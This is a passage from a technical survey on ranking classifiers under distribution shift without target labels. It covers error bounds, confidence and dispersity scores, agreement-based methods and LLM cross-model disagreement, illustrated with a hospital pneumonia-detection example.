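Each covariance is the product of one number for model i, one for model j, and a factor shared by all pairs. A matrix of such products has rank one, and its leading eigenvector lists the models' numbers. Sorting the models by their entries in this eigenvector ranks them by balanced accuracy.

Suppose the hospital has three models, half the patients are sick, and the covariances are 0.48 between models 1 and 2, 0.32 between models 1 and 3, and 0.24 between models 2 and 3. Multiplying the two covariances that involve model 1 and dividing by the third gives (2π₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so model 1 has a balanced accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for model 2 and 0.7 for model 3. If the hospital did not know how many patients were sick, it could not compute these values, but it could still rank the models, because the unknown factor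 4r(1 − r) multiplies every model's result equally.

The covariances would be the same if every model's predictions were reversed, so the team also has to assume something like most models being better than chance. The team must estimate the covariances from a finite number of scans, and the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of scans.

Balanced accuracy may rank models differently from accuracy. In the label-shift column of the table above, model g is right on 90% of patients because it labels everyone healthy and only 10% are sick. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, compared with 80% for model f. A hospital that wants to find pneumonia would probably prefer f.

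Independence is a strong assumption for models trained on similar data. In Parisi and colleagues' analysis, the covariance matrix has rank two when a group of classifiers, which they call a cartel, predicts something other than the true label. They are concerned with deliberate manipulation, but models that share a shortcut produce the same pattern by accident.

Suppose three of six models follow a marker in the corner of the scan, each matching it 95% of the time. At the target hospital, half the patients have pneumonia, and the marker appears on half the scans, independently of pneumonia. The other three models have a balanced accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. The covariance is 0.81 between any two marker-following models, 0.36 between any two of the others, and zero across the groups. The leading eigenvector has nonzero entries only for the marker-following models, so the method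 ranks them first, although they do no better than chance at detecting pneumonia.

### The Ben-David bound and its unobservable term

Another line of theory gives up on exact values and asks how high the target error could be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, are the usual reference for bounds of this type. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a current form for a model h and a class F of possible classifiers:

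target error of h ≤ source error of h + disc(h) + λ

The team can measure the source error on held-out labelled data.

Each classifier in F disagrees with h on some share of the target inputs and some share of the source inputs. The discrepancy, disc(h), is the largest value, across F, of the target share minus the source share. Computing it requires no labels, although finding the maximum can be computationally intractable.

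The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in F achieves. It is small if one classifier works well on both distributions, and computing it requires target labels. In the haze example, if F contains every rule based on haze alone, λ is 0.37 under covariate shift and 0.48 under label shift.

The proof uses f*, the classifier that achieves λ. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h disagrees with f* or f* is also wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its disagreement with f* on the target plus the target error of f*. This disagreement exceeds the disagreement on the source by at most disc(h), and the disagreement on the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of f*. Since the source and target errors of f* add up to λ, the target error of h is at most its source error plus disc(h) plus λ.

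Older versions of the bound use a divergence that takes the maximum over all pairs of classifiers in F, so it does not depend on h. If the candidates share the same F and features, this divergence and λ are the same for all of them, and ranking by the bound is the same as ranking by source error. The discrepancy disc(h) is specific to each model, so a bound that uses it can rank the candidates differently.

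Reducing the measurable terms may not lower the target error. Stavropoulos warns that reweighting the source data to shrink the discrepancy can raise λ by any amount, and the team cannot detect the increase. He also proves a sharper bound. Each classifier in F is assigned a value, which is the share of target inputs on which it disagrees with h minus its source error. The target error of h is at most the largest of these values plus λ. Calculating the values requires only source labels and target inputs, but the bound still depends on λ.

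### Disagreement discrepancy and ODD

To get a bound that a team can compute, Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), replace the unobservable term with an assumption about how bad the true labels could be. They start from an identity. If one labelling function y* gives the correct labels in both source and target, then

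target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y*)

where Δ(h, y*) is the disagreement between h and y* on the target minus their disagreement on the source. The team does not know y* on the target. It therefore trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy with h is at least as large as that of y*. Their reasoning is that nature did not choose the true labels to make h fail, whereas the team trained the critic for exactly that purpose.

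Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(h, critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples. The last term allows for sampling error. With 5,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, it adds about 4.8 points. With 1,000 of each, it adds 10.7.

The critic is a linear classifier on either h's learned features or h's logits. Rosenfeld and Garg tested both versions on 11 image collections with several training methods. For models trained without domain-adversarial methods, the feature version always gave a valid bound, but its estimates were on average 28 points from the true error. The logit version gave a valid bound in 99% of cases and was off by 15 points on average. A confidence-based method from Garg and colleagues was closer, at under 7 points, but it underestimated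 the error in 71% of cases.

Domain-adversarial methods train a model so that source and target inputs have similar features. This makes it hard for the critic to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. For these models, the bound based on logits held in only 75% of cases. A low discrepancy may mean that the model is accurate or that its training hid the difference between the two hospitals.

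*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) refines the method for cases where source and target inputs overlap. In the overlap, the original objective trains the critic to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with h on similar target inputs, which can make the critic too pessimistic. *ODD* trains another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and uses it to give less weight to the critic's disagreement on target inputs that could have come from the source. The bound needs the extra assumption that h is at least as accurate on target inputs in the overlap as on source inputs there.

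For models trained without domain-adversarial methods, ODD with logits reduced the average distance between the bound and the true error from 15.3 points to 11.9, but the share of valid bounds fell from 99% to 93%. Mishra and Liu also state the original bound in a more general form that allows source and target data to have different labelling functions. That form includes λ again, so they follow Rosenfeld and Garg in assuming a common labelling function, which makes λ zero. Neither method is safe under concept shift, such as a change in what doctors call pneumonia.

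### Why an upper bound does not give an order

Suppose model A's target error is proved to be at most 40% and model B's at most 30%. Both bounds would hold if the true errors were 15% for A and 28% for B, but picking B for its lower bound would mean a regret of 13 points. Each bound equals the true error plus some slack, and differences in slack can change the order of the models just as model-specific errors in a proxy can. When bounds are 12 or 15 points from the truth on average and the candidates are within a few points of each other, differences in slack can easily determine the ranking.

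Choosing the model with the lowest error bound still makes sense for a hospital that wants a guarantee. In the example, the hospital knows that model B will be wrong on at most 30% of scans, while the best guarantee it has for model A is at most 40%.

To prove that one model is better, the team also needs a lower limit on the other's error, and disagreement can provide one. Wherever two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so their errors add up to at least P(D). If model f's error is at most 10% and it disagrees with model g on 25% of scans, then g's error is at least 15%, so f is better. In general, f is better whenever P(D) is more than twice the upper bound on its error. This test can rule out very weak candidates, but two good models rarely disagree often enough for it to show which is better.

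## Confidence scores tested on pools of trained classifiers

Provable bounds are usually too loose to separate two good models, so most researchers rank models with scores that have no guarantee. The simplest scores measure the confidence of each model's predictions.

### Average confidence and entropy

Average confidence, the mean of the highest class probabilities, ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Entropy takes this into account:

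H(p) = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. With three classes, the predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence but entropies of 0.67 and 0.95. A team that uses entropy as a proxy averages it over the target inputs and picks the model with the lowest average.

Both scores are unreliable for ranking if some models are more overconfident than others. For example, dividing all of a model's logits by a constant changes its average confidence but none of its predictions.

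### Correcting each model's overconfidence

Labelled source data show how overconfident each model is, at least on the source. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use this in a score called difference of confidences, or DoC. It starts from source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence between source and target:

DoC = source accuracy − (source confidence − target confidence)

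Rearranging the terms gives

DoC = target confidence − (source confidence − source accuracy)

The bracketed term is now the model's overconfidence on the source. In the earlier example, confidence was 15 points too high for one model and 5 points too high for the other, so target confidences of 80% and 75% put the worse model first. Subtracting 15 and 5 gives 65% and 70%, which are the true accuracies. DoC also ranks models correctly if their overconfidence grows by the same amount under the shift.

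Guillory and colleagues tested DoC on 12 ImageNet classifiers, which sort photographs into 1,000 categories, under six natural shifts. DoC's accuracy estimates were off by 7.2 points on average, compared with 9.2 for average confidence. Fitting a regression on artificially corrupted images reduced DoC's error to 5.0 points. But the regression version was still off by 39 points on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because an ImageNet classifier mislabels them.

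Garg and colleagues, whose impossibility result appears in the previous section, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a model is right on 80% of held-out source scans. ATC sets the threshold at the confidence level that 80% of those scans exceed, say 0.9. If 65% of the target scans have confidence above 0.9, ATC estimates the target accuracy at 65%. The scans above the threshold don't have to be the ones the model gets right, because the method only matches the percentage of source scans above the threshold to the source accuracy. ATC can also use negative entropy in place of confidence.

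ATC corrects for differences in overconfidence because each model has its own threshold, fitted on source labels. A second, more cautious model might be right on 78% of source scans and have a threshold of 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 70% of target scans, ATC ranks it above the first model, even if its average confidence is lower. Applying any strictly increasing function to all of a model's confidences changes their average, but the threshold moves with them, so the same scans stay above it and ATC's estimate is unchanged. DoC, by contrast, corrects only for a constant offset in confidence.

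If the target data looked exactly like the source data, ATC would equal source accuracy and so rank the models in the same order. A model's ATC is lower than its source accuracy when more of its predictions fall below the threshold on the target than on the source.

ATC estimates accuracy correctly only if the share of predictions below its threshold matches the error rate on the target. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple case with two classes, one genuine feature and one shortcut. The model makes mistakes only where the shortcut points to the wrong class and the genuine feature is weak, and all of its predictions below the threshold also come from inputs where the shortcut is misleading. If such inputs become twice as common, errors and low-confidence predictions both double, so ATC stays correct. If the target lacks the strongest values of the genuine feature, ATC can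 overestimate accuracy.

In their experiments, estimates of one network's accuracy on natural variants of ImageNet were off by 18.1 points using average confidence and by 2.1 points using ATC with entropy. ATC was less accurate when the target classes contained subtypes absent from training, with average errors of 7 to 18 points across four datasets. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also warns that ATC can be substantially biased for radar if conditions change the relation between a detector's scores and its errors.

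### Why researchers add dispersity

A model can make every prediction with high confidence while assigning nearly all inputs to a few classes. According to Deng and colleagues, this often happens under distribution shift, when the target inputs form large clusters in the model's feature space that don't match the source classes. Confidence scores don't detect this, so several newer scores also measure dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions are spread across classes.

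The simplest dispersity score is class entropy, the entropy of the model's average prediction over the target set. Three other scores combine dispersity with confidence.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix P, which has one row per input and one column per class. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023), an earlier paper by Deng and others, uses it to estimate accuracy. With n inputs and k classes, the score is

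‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) × n)

If the model assigns every input to a class with probability 1, each singular value is the square root of the number of inputs assigned to one class. When n is at least k, the score then equals Σ √(pⱼ/k), where pⱼ is the share of inputs assigned to class j. This sum is largest when the shares are equal.

Confidence optimal transport (COT) comes from *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023). It assigns each target input a label so that the labels match the source data's class frequencies and the average of 1 minus the model's probability for the assigned label is as low as possible. That average is the predicted error. Without the frequency constraint, each input would get the model's own prediction, and the predicted error would be 1 minus average confidence. The constraint can only raise this value, so COT never predicts a lower error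 than average confidence does. Deng and colleagues replace the source frequencies with equal ones.

SoftmaxCorr, by Tu and colleagues, computes the matrix C = PᵀP/n. An off-diagonal entry is large when the model often splits its probability between the two corresponding classes. The score is the cosine similarity between C and a diagonal matrix of the expected class frequencies. It equals 1 when the model is certain of every answer and predicts each class as often as expected.

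The following table compares the scores for four imaginary models on ten equally common classes. Higher is better for every score except COT, where lower is better.

| Model's predictions | Average confidence | Class entropy | Nuclear norm | COT | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every class equally probable for every input | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Certain, always the same class | 1.00 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
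| Certain, spread evenly over five classes | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Certain, spread evenly over all ten | 1.00 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Average confidence is the same for the last three models, although the second can't be more than 10% accurate. Class entropy is the same for the first and last models, even though the first model's predictions are uninformative. The three combined scores all rank the last model highest. But none of them measures whether the predictions are correct, so a model that was fully confident, spread its predictions evenly across the classes and got every input wrong would also get a perfect score.

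Tu and colleagues tested the certainty and diversity parts of SoftmaxCorr separately to see whether both matter. On CINIC, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.643 for certainty alone, 0.543 for diversity alone, and 0.821 for the full score.

### The 2025 benchmark of twelve scores

Deng and colleagues compared twelve scores on several pools of models. For ImageNet, they used 180 publicly available classifiers and 90 vision-language models, which classify an image by matching it to text descriptions of the classes. The six target sets included sketches, blurred photographs, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-V2, which is a newly collected replica of the original test set. For CIFAR-10, they used 65 networks and four target sets, one of which had heavy random noise.

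A third group of pools, with more realistic shifts, contained 45 models that detect tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17), 66 that identify animals in wildlife photographs (iWildCam), and a set of public models for DomainNet, a dataset of pictures in different styles.

The table shows the rank correlation between each score and true performance, with the sign of COT reversed so that higher is better. The source accuracy figures come from Tu and colleagues, who used the same number of CIFAR-10 and Camelyon17 models and a slightly smaller ImageNet pool. The last row averages the three groups of pools.

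| Target data | Source accuracy | Average confidence | ATC | Class entropy | Nuclear norm | COT | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.954 | 0.709 | 0.994 | 0.483 | 0.939 | 0.828 | 0.921 |
| ImageNet, mean of six sets | 0.627 | 0.809 | 0.942 | 0.485 | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.949 |
| CINIC | 0.866 | 0.651 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.727 | 0.705 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-10-Noise | 0.641 | 0.049 | 0.220 | 0.810 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.931 |
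| Camelyon17 | −0.021 | 0.192 | 0.111 | 0.581 | 0.772 | 0.682 | 0.630 |
| DomainNet | – | 0.598 | 0.706 | 0.632 | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.855 |
| iWildCam | – | 0.912 | 0.835 | −0.415 | 0.876 | 0.864 | 0.619 |
| Overall | – | 0.656 | 0.760 | 0.529 | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.845 |

The nuclear norm has the best overall average, but ATC ranked the models better on 7 of the 13 target sets. ATC's average is lower because it sometimes fails badly. Its lowest correlation was 0.111, compared with 0.727 for the nuclear norm.

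ATC's two worst results came on CIFAR-10-Noise and Camelyon17. On both, average confidence was nearly useless and class entropy did much better. Perhaps the weaker models assigned most inputs to a few classes while remaining confident. On Camelyon17, source accuracy was no help either, consistent with Miller and colleagues' results on tissue slides. With 45 models, the approximation used earlier for rank correlations gives a 95% interval of about −0.20 to 0.40 for ATC and 0.61 to 0.87 for the nuclear norm. Some of these models differ only in random seed, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the gap is probably not due to chance.

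Some Camelyon17 results differ between the two papers. For ATC, Tu and colleagues report −0.111 and Deng and colleagues report 0.111. For SoftmaxCorr, Tu and colleagues report 0.420 and Deng and colleagues report 0.630. ATC is close to useless on Camelyon17 whichever value is correct.

Source accuracy is hard to beat when the shift is mild. It ranked the models better than the nuclear norm did on ImageNet-V2, CINIC and CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10. ATC beat source accuracy on all three, though by at most 0.04 on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2. But ATC did much worse than source accuracy on CIFAR-10-Noise.

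ATC's large advantage over source accuracy on the other ImageNet sets depends partly on which models are in the pool. Source accuracy ranks a mixture of vision-language models and ordinary classifiers poorly, so a hospital whose candidates are all of one kind would probably gain less from using ATC instead.

Entropy, which uses the whole probability distribution, ranked the models worse than average confidence did on all 13 target sets. Tu and colleagues had more success with the average gap between the two highest class probabilities, which raised the mean correlation on ImageNet from 0.810 to 0.857.

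A score that estimates accuracy well can still rank models poorly. Average energy, which is computed from the raw logits, explained 80% of the variance in accuracy when Deng and colleagues followed individual models across test sets, but its rank correlation across models was only 0.416. Tu and colleagues also found no clear correlation when they computed SoftmaxCorr from logits. They suggest this is because logit ranges differ greatly between models.

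On ImageNet, SoftmaxCorr had a slightly higher Spearman correlation than ATC, but ATC had a higher top-weighted tau (0.916 against 0.885).

Researchers who worked on the benchmark also helped develop some of the winning scores. Deng worked on both the nuclear norm and SoftmaxCorr, and Tu and Zheng worked on SoftmaxCorr. But COT, which came second overall, is another team's work, and MaNo, which Deng also helped develop, reached only 0.667. A medical study by a different group, Xiong and colleagues, had less favourable results. Even the best selection rules left substantial regret, including BNM, which is based on the nuclear norm.

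### When some classes are much more common than others

Rewarding dispersity can be a mistake when the true classes are unbalanced. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia. A perfect model labels 5% of patients sick. A second model labels all the sick patients correctly but also labels a quarter of the healthy ones sick, so it is 76% accurate. If both models assign full confidence to every prediction, their scores are as follows.

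| | Perfect model | 76% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Class entropy | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| SoftmaxCorr with the true class frequencies | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Class entropy and the nuclear norm rank the worse model first. COT would do the same if it assumed equal class frequencies. This degree of imbalance is realistic for X-rays. In one source collection that Larrea and colleagues used, only 1.3% of the scans were positive for pneumonia before they removed most of the negative ones.

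In the benchmark, class entropy had a correlation of −0.415 on iWildCam, where some of the 182 animal classes are far more common than others, and −0.554 on ImageNet-A, which is also unbalanced. Picking the model with the most even predictions would have been worse than picking at random. The nuclear norm's formula also gives the highest score to an even spread of predictions, although Deng and colleagues say it assumes no particular class frequencies. Yet the nuclear norm reached correlations of 0.876 on iWildCam and 0.839 on ImageNet-A. It depends on confidence as well, which alone reached 0.912 on iWildCam.

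To study class imbalance, Deng and colleagues removed images from ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs, so that some classes became rarer than others. Class entropy tracked accuracy poorly at every level of imbalance, while average confidence and DoC tracked it well throughout. The nuclear norm, COT and SoftmaxCorr were reliable when the rarest class was at least 40% as common as the most common one, but less so below that. The study used a single network on many test sets, so the results show how well these scores estimate one network's accuracy, but not how well they rank different networks.

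SoftmaxCorr can account for class imbalance if it has an estimate of the class frequencies. Tu and colleagues estimate them by averaging a large vision-language model's predictions on the target images. On ObjectNet, which is imbalanced, SoftmaxCorr still ranked the candidates well when the estimate came from a less accurate vision-language model, and it did even better with the true frequencies.

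To test whether SoftmaxCorr's results come mostly from the outside model's answers, Tu and colleagues ranked the candidates by how often their predictions differed from that model's. The correlations ranged from −0.379 to 0.746 on six target sets, and SoftmaxCorr did better on all of them. A hospital may not have a suitable outside model, since the general-purpose CLIP was the worst of Larrea and colleagues' six candidates on chest X-rays. The hospital could instead take the frequency of pneumonia from its own records, if diagnostic practice and the mix of patients haven't changed much.

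There also have to be enough inputs to estimate the class frequencies. When Tu and colleagues kept only 5% of ImageNet-V2, SoftmaxCorr's correlation fell from 0.921 to 0.791. With 1% of CINIC, it fell from 0.821 to 0.596. A few hundred images are too few to measure how evenly a model uses 1,000 classes, though they may be enough for a hospital with only two classes.

Li and colleagues explain that models trained on imbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. A single correction for all classes then fails if the rare classes become more common. Their method therefore corrects each class separately, giving ATC one threshold per predicted class. Across three classification tasks with 197 shifts, this lowered the average error of ATC's accuracy estimates from 4.38 to 3.50 points.

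### Confidence scores for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it generates, and there are many ways to turn these into a single confidence score. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) applies ATC to several such scores. The median error of its accuracy estimates ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the score. A team without target labels would struggle to know which score to use.

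Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *NEX*, tested ranking on four families of about 20 models each. They made the models by taking pairs of Qwen3 language models, one tuned to answer directly and the other to reason at length, and merging their weights in different proportions. They scored every model on 100 unlabelled problems, then compared the scores with accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks.

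| Score | Pearson correlation with accuracy | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability of the tokens | 0.074 | 8.96 |
| Length of the answer | 0.743 | 6.22 |
| Total entropy of the tokens | 0.748 | 6.22 |
| NEX | 0.778 | 2.67 |

Mean log-probability is the closest equivalent of average confidence, and it was almost unrelated to accuracy. Total entropy did much better, but it grows with the length of the answer, so it may mostly measure how long a model reasons. NEX, Chen and colleagues' own score, measures whether neurons that become active while a model explores a problem are reused later in its reasoning, so computing it requires access to the model's internal activations. Its correlation with accuracy was only slightly higher than that of total entropy, but its regret was less than half as large.

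Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy first rose and then fell as the models explored more, producing more high-entropy passages. A proxy with this relation to accuracy can't rank models by itself, because the best models have intermediate values.

The experiment differs from the hospital's case because the 100 mathematics problems came from a separate collection, not from the benchmarks. The poor result for log-probability shows that confidence on one set of questions was a bad guide to accuracy on others. Confidence on the benchmark questions themselves might have been more informative.

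## Agreement between models as a sign of accuracy

Confidence scores use one model's predictions at a time, so they miss any mistake that the model makes with full confidence. A second model might get that input right, and the disagreement would show that at least one of the two is wrong. But the agreement rate between two models can't show which is more accurate, because it is the same for both. If two models agree on 74% of a hospital's scans, the hospital still needs a third model, a consensus of several models, or accuracy on source data to rank them.

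To see how a third model helps, suppose there are two classes and the models err independently of each other. Two models with accuracies a₁ and a₃ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a₁a₃ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₃). Comparing models 1 and 2 by their agreement with model 3 gives

agreement(1, 3) − agreement(2, 3) = (a₁ − a₂)(2a₃ − 1)

Of models 1 and 2, the more accurate one agrees more often with model 3, provided that model 3 beats chance. If the three models have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of scans, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. Average agreement with the other two models is then 70% for model 1, 68% for model 2 and 64% for model 3. This ranks the models correctly, but the best two differ by only two points in average agreement, compared with ten in accuracy. These figures assume that the models' errors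 are independent, and the spectral method described earlier relies on a similar assumption.

### Two training runs of one procedure

The simplest method, which Nakkiran and Bansal proposed before Jiang and colleagues did, uses the agreement between two training runs as an estimate of accuracy. It can compare training procedures but not individual models, for the reasons given in the theory section.

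Under distribution shift, the estimate is often poor. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested it on 18 shifted image datasets in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026). Its average error was 14.9 points, the largest of the nine existing methods they compared, while the best method's was 6.7 points.

Agreement between runs has done better at choosing a procedure when there is no shift. Nikolaou trained each candidate procedure on two separate halves of the data and chose the one whose predictions changed least. On 15 datasets with noisy labels, this method had 60% less regret than choosing by accuracy on held-out examples, whose labels were also noisy. It can fail if a candidate is too simple for the task, because a procedure that always answers "healthy", for example, is perfectly stable.

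### Agreement-on-the-line

Miller and colleagues found that source and target accuracy often lie almost on a straight line after rescaling, but finding that line requires target labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate it without them. They plotted how often pairs of neural networks agreed on source data against how often the same pairs agreed on target data. When accuracy lay on a line, agreement usually lay on nearly the same line.

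The axes use the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The simpler version of the method, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Measure every pair's agreement on source inputs and on target inputs.
2. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
3. Put each model's source accuracy into the same equation to estimate its target accuracy.

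Suppose a hospital has three models with the following results.

| | Source | Source, probit | Target | Target, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of models 1 and 2 | 92% | 1.41 | 79.5% | 0.82 |
| Agreement of models 1 and 3 | 88% | 1.18 | 73.9% | 0.64 |
| Agreement of models 2 and 3 | 84% | 0.99 | 69.0% | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of model 1 | 95% | 1.64 | 84.5% (estimate) | 1.02 |
| Accuracy of model 2 | 90% | 1.28 | 76.6% (estimate) | 0.73 |
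| Accuracy of model 3 | 85% | 1.04 | 70.2% (estimate) | 0.53 |

The three agreement rows give a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. For model 1, 0.8 × 1.64 − 0.3 is about 1.02, which corresponds to an accuracy of 84.5%.

The estimates are useful, but they rank the models in the order the hospital already had, because a single line with a positive slope always preserves the order of source accuracy. ALine-S can therefore improve on the source ranking only if the models lie on different lines or the slope is negative. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing the model with the highest source accuracy when the linear relationship holds.

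In model selection, agreement adds a check on whether source accuracy is reliable. Baek and colleagues tested 50 models on an ImageNet shift and at least 150 models on each of seven other shifts. The table below shows five of the eight shifts. R² is 1 if the points lie exactly on a line and 0 if there is no linear relation. ATC is the thresholded-confidence method from the previous section.

| Target data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Error of ALine-D (points) | Error of ATC (points) |
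|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

Agreement correctly showed that source accuracy was unreliable on the tissue slides. But when the check fails, the hospital still doesn't know which model to choose. The check is also specific to neural networks, because the agreement line did not match the accuracy line for other model types, such as random forests and logistic regression.

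ALine-D, the more elaborate version, can change the order. For every pair, it uses the models' own target agreement to estimate the average of their two target accuracies on the probit scale, then solves all these equations together. With n models, the solution for model i is

a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy of i) + b + (2/(n − 2)) Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the distance by which the target agreement of models i and j lies above the line. The first two terms are the ALine-S estimate, and the last raises models that agree with the rest of the pool more than expected. Suppose one of ten models lies 0.05 above the line in all nine of its pairs. Its estimate then rises by 0.11 on the probit scale, or about three percentage points if its accuracy is near 77%.

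It is less clear whether this correction improves rankings. Baek and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.995 for ALine-D, but they measured it for one network across many types of image corruption, which does not test how well ALine-D ranks different models.

### When the line fails or there are several lines

The accuracy line can slope downward if models that are more accurate on source data rely more heavily on a misleading feature. Sanyal and colleagues show that this can happen to a linear classifier when it puts some weight on irrelevant features, the shift moves those features against their weights, and many inputs lie close to the decision boundary. Agreement may not reveal the problem, because models that rely on the same misleading feature agree on both source and target data, and so appear more accurate than they are.

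Most current models start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that teams adapt to a task. *Agreement-on-the-Line* mostly studied networks trained from scratch, whose predictions vary more between runs. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of producing varied models from one foundation model: starting the final layer from different random weights, changing the order of the training data, and training on different subsets of the data.

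Only random starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. Models trained with different data orders or different data subsets agreed too often on target data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's average error was 15% of the true value with random starting weights, 37% with different data orders and 36% with different subsets. A team that fine-tunes one foundation model several times without resetting the final layer could therefore get badly wrong estimates.

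Results for models built on different foundation models depended on the type of data. Language models based on GPT, OPT and Llama fell on one line, so source accuracy ranked them well, but image models with different pre-training can fall on different lines. Agreement was unreliable for foundation models used without fine-tuning. The favourable comparisons with other methods exclude shifts on which the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less.

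ALine-S could improve a ranking when model families have different lines. Suppose family A has the line from the example above, and family B has the same slope but an intercept of 0.1. A family B model with 90% source accuracy then has a higher estimated target accuracy (87%) than a family A model with 95% source accuracy (84.5%). The hospital would have to fit a separate line for each family, which takes several varied models from each.

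### A separate model as the reference

Another approach is to treat one reference model's predictions as the true labels and measure how often each candidate agrees with them. If the reference is wrong on a share r of target inputs, each candidate's agreement with it differs from the candidate's accuracy by at most r. By the earlier argument about errors of at most ε, choosing the candidate with the highest agreement has a regret of at most 2r.

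Self-training ensembles are meant to make r small. According to Baek and colleagues, the reference used by Chuang and others was a group of models trained to treat source and target inputs alike. Jiefeng Chen and others then improved this group by self-training, in which models learn from their own predictions on unlabelled inputs. This takes extra training, and a mistake that most of the group shares can become a training label.

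FRAP, proposed by Li, Zhao and colleagues, uses a foundation model such as CLIP to build a reference. It rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble those of the tested model, then averages the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident on each image. It scores each image by how closely the tested model's probabilities match this average. As in ATC, a threshold fitted on labelled source data turns the scores into an accuracy estimate.

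With CLIP, FRAP had an average error of 6.5 points on the 18 datasets, slightly below the 6.7 of the best existing method, and it was the most accurate method on six of them. Using CLIP's predictions directly as labels gave an error of 10.3. With random predictions in place of CLIP's, FRAP's error rose only to 8.1, still below ATC's 8.5. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the tested model's own confidence and the threshold, rather than from outside knowledge.

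These experiments measured estimation error, not ranking. FRAP also mixes each candidate's predictions into the reference for that candidate, so it compares an overconfident candidate partly with itself. A general-purpose reference may be less accurate than the candidates, as CLIP was on chest X-rays.

Agreement with a reference model can also mislead when the candidates are more accurate than the reference. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one language model's answers to grade the others. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. For example, a judge that is right 80% of the time would give a perfect model a score of 80%, while a close copy of the judge could score nearly 100%.

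### Detecting single errors in language models

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second language model to find wrong answers. The first model writes an answer, and the second computes the probability it would have given to each token of that answer. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_T, the score is

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

A high score means the second model gave the answer a low probability. The second model doesn't have to generate its own answer, so the method takes little compute.

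Performance was measured by AUROC, here the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one (0.5 is chance). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average AUROC over 15 pairs of models was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. It was 0.75 for pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points. Among those pairs, checking whether the two models gave the same answer did about as well on MMLU (0.76) and much better on school mathematics problems (0.90 against 0.62), although it requires the second model to write an answer.

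The method fails when both models make the same mistakes. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers to trivia questions with supporting text, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85.

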